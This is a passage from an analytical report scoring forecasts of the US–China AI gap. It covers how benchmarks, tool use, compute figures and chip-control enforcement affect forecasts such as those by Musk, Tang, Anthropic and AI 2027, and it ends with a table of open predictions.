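Musk recognized that his forecast depended on how the gap was measured. In a follow-up reported by the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (윤, 2026, *머스크 “中 AI, 내년 3월 미국 따라잡아”…칭화대 교수 “더 빨라*), he told Tang that Chinese models might catch up on benchmarks before the first quarter, but that catching up in real usefulness even by then would be very impressive. He said Anthropic's focus on usefulness shows up more in its revenue than in its test scores. Tang conceded that China is weak on AI revenue.

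However, revenue is a poor way to score the forecast. Chinese labs charge less, give away many of their models and can't easily sell to some Western customers, so a Chinese model could be as useful as Fable 5 and still earn much less.

A forecast's accuracy can depend on whether the models may use tools, a setting few forecasts mention. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (2026) compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Without tools, DeepSeek scored 36.8 and Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search the web and run code, they scored 63.9 and 63.6. A forecast that DeepSeek would match Opus 5 on this exam would therefore be right with tools and wrong by almost 20 points without them.

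Allen's forecast has a different weakness, in that it is hard to prove wrong. In *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, Lim (2025) reports that Allen's think tank, CSIS, considered it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two. Every measurement since has been consistent with that view, but almost any plausible outcome would have been, including both parity and a wide gap.

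### Which reasoning worked

Assuming that the lag would stay about the same has worked better than almost any other forecasting approach, including most arguments based on a single new model. *AI 2027* made roughly this assumption for mid-2026. The approach would miss a real change in the lag, however. Forecasters tended to move too far towards parity after R1 and K3, each of which brought China closer for a while before American companies released new models.

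Reasoning from compute did well on chips and badly on models. The mistake was to expect a large lead in chips to produce a large lead in time. Amodei's own figures suggest otherwise. He guessed that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. With compute for the largest runs growing fivefold, effective compute would grow 20-fold, and a tenfold advantage would be worth

ln 10 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months.

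A nine-month gap could matter a great deal if AI is improving very fast, which was his main concern. But it is much smaller than "unipolar world" suggests, and Chinese labs needed only modest help from rental or distillation to narrow it.

Forecasts that assumed strict enforcement were the least accurate. According to Heim, the United States had repeatedly acted too late, for example on China's HBM stockpile and on the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. Forecasters in early 2025 had little reason to expect the next loophole to close faster.

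Some forecasters also stand to gain from their forecasts. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and Nvidia wants looser ones. Shares in Tang's company rose 37% in Hong Kong on 22 June, days after his exchange with Musk, though GLM-5.2 had also just come out. Lin's and Tang's doubts in January carry more weight because both men were talking down their own companies' prospects, but they may have hoped to persuade Beijing to help them get more chips.

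### Forecasts still open

These are the main open forecasts, each with a test. Where the forecaster named no test, the one given here uses the ECI. ECI scores can shift when Epoch AI updates the index, so a result within two points of the target would be inconclusive.

| Forecast | Due | What would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| Tang: a Chinese equal of Fable 5 | 31 December 2026 | A Chinese model released by then scores about 161 |
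| Musk: the same, on benchmarks | 31 March 2027 | A Chinese model released by then scores about 161 |
| Musk: the same, on usefulness | 31 March 2027 | It also equals Fable 5 on private tests and long tasks |
| *AI 2027*: China steals an American lab's best model | February 2027 | Credible public evidence of the theft |
| Ahmed's headline: a lag of up to nine months | None | The lag on leading US models of late 2026 is about nine months |
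| Anthropic: a lead of 12–24 months with tight controls | 2028 | US leaders of 2028 go unmatched for at least a year |
| Anthropic: a lead of a few months otherwise | 2028 | Chinese models match US leaders of 2028 in under six months |
| Lin: under 20% chance of overtaking | January 2029 to January 2031 | No single outcome can prove it |

Lin's forecast is a probability, so a Chinese model that led the ECI in 2029 would count against it without refuting it.

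Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has the most detailed forecast for 2028. The company thinks that if Washington closes the loopholes in chip controls and stops distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead, and China would not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Otherwise, Chinese models would be only a few months behind. Anthropic doesn't say how likely either outcome is.

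Some of what Anthropic asked for has since happened. The November rule restricts rental, Nvidia now tracks its chips, and the American labs have tightened their safeguards against distillation. But Anthropic also wanted stricter limits on China's access to chipmaking machines and their servicing, so if the lead stays short, it could reasonably say that its condition was only partly met. To make the forecast useful, someone would need to decide now how much enforcement would meet the condition. A lag of six to eleven months, where much of the recent record falls, would fit neither of Anthropic's outcomes. Because lags take time to measure, the one for a model released in December 2028 might not be known until the end of 2029.

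Prediction markets cover narrower questions. Polymarket, a betting site, has run monthly markets on which company has the best AI model, usually settled by Arena's ratings. These are easy to score, but they only show whether a Chinese company is in first place. A two-month lag and a two-year lag would give the same result, so the prices are of little use for judging whether the gap is widening.

The most recent forecasts are more pessimistic about China. Hindustan Times wrote after 30 November that the usual lag of about six months "may soon change" and that the next year would probably be painful for Chinese labs, though the restrictions "won't work for ever". It did not estimate how much the lag would grow.

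Ahmed's headline of 27 November was that Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". A lag of three months would fit that wording, but the more interesting reading is that the lag will reach nine months. The best public model at the time was Claude Fable 5.2. Counting from late November, the lag will have reached nine months if the first Chinese model to match Fable 5.2 appears around August 2027. A match by May 2027 would mean the lag had stayed at six months or less. A nine-month lag would be long but not new, since Kimi K2.5 was nine months behind o3 in January 2026.
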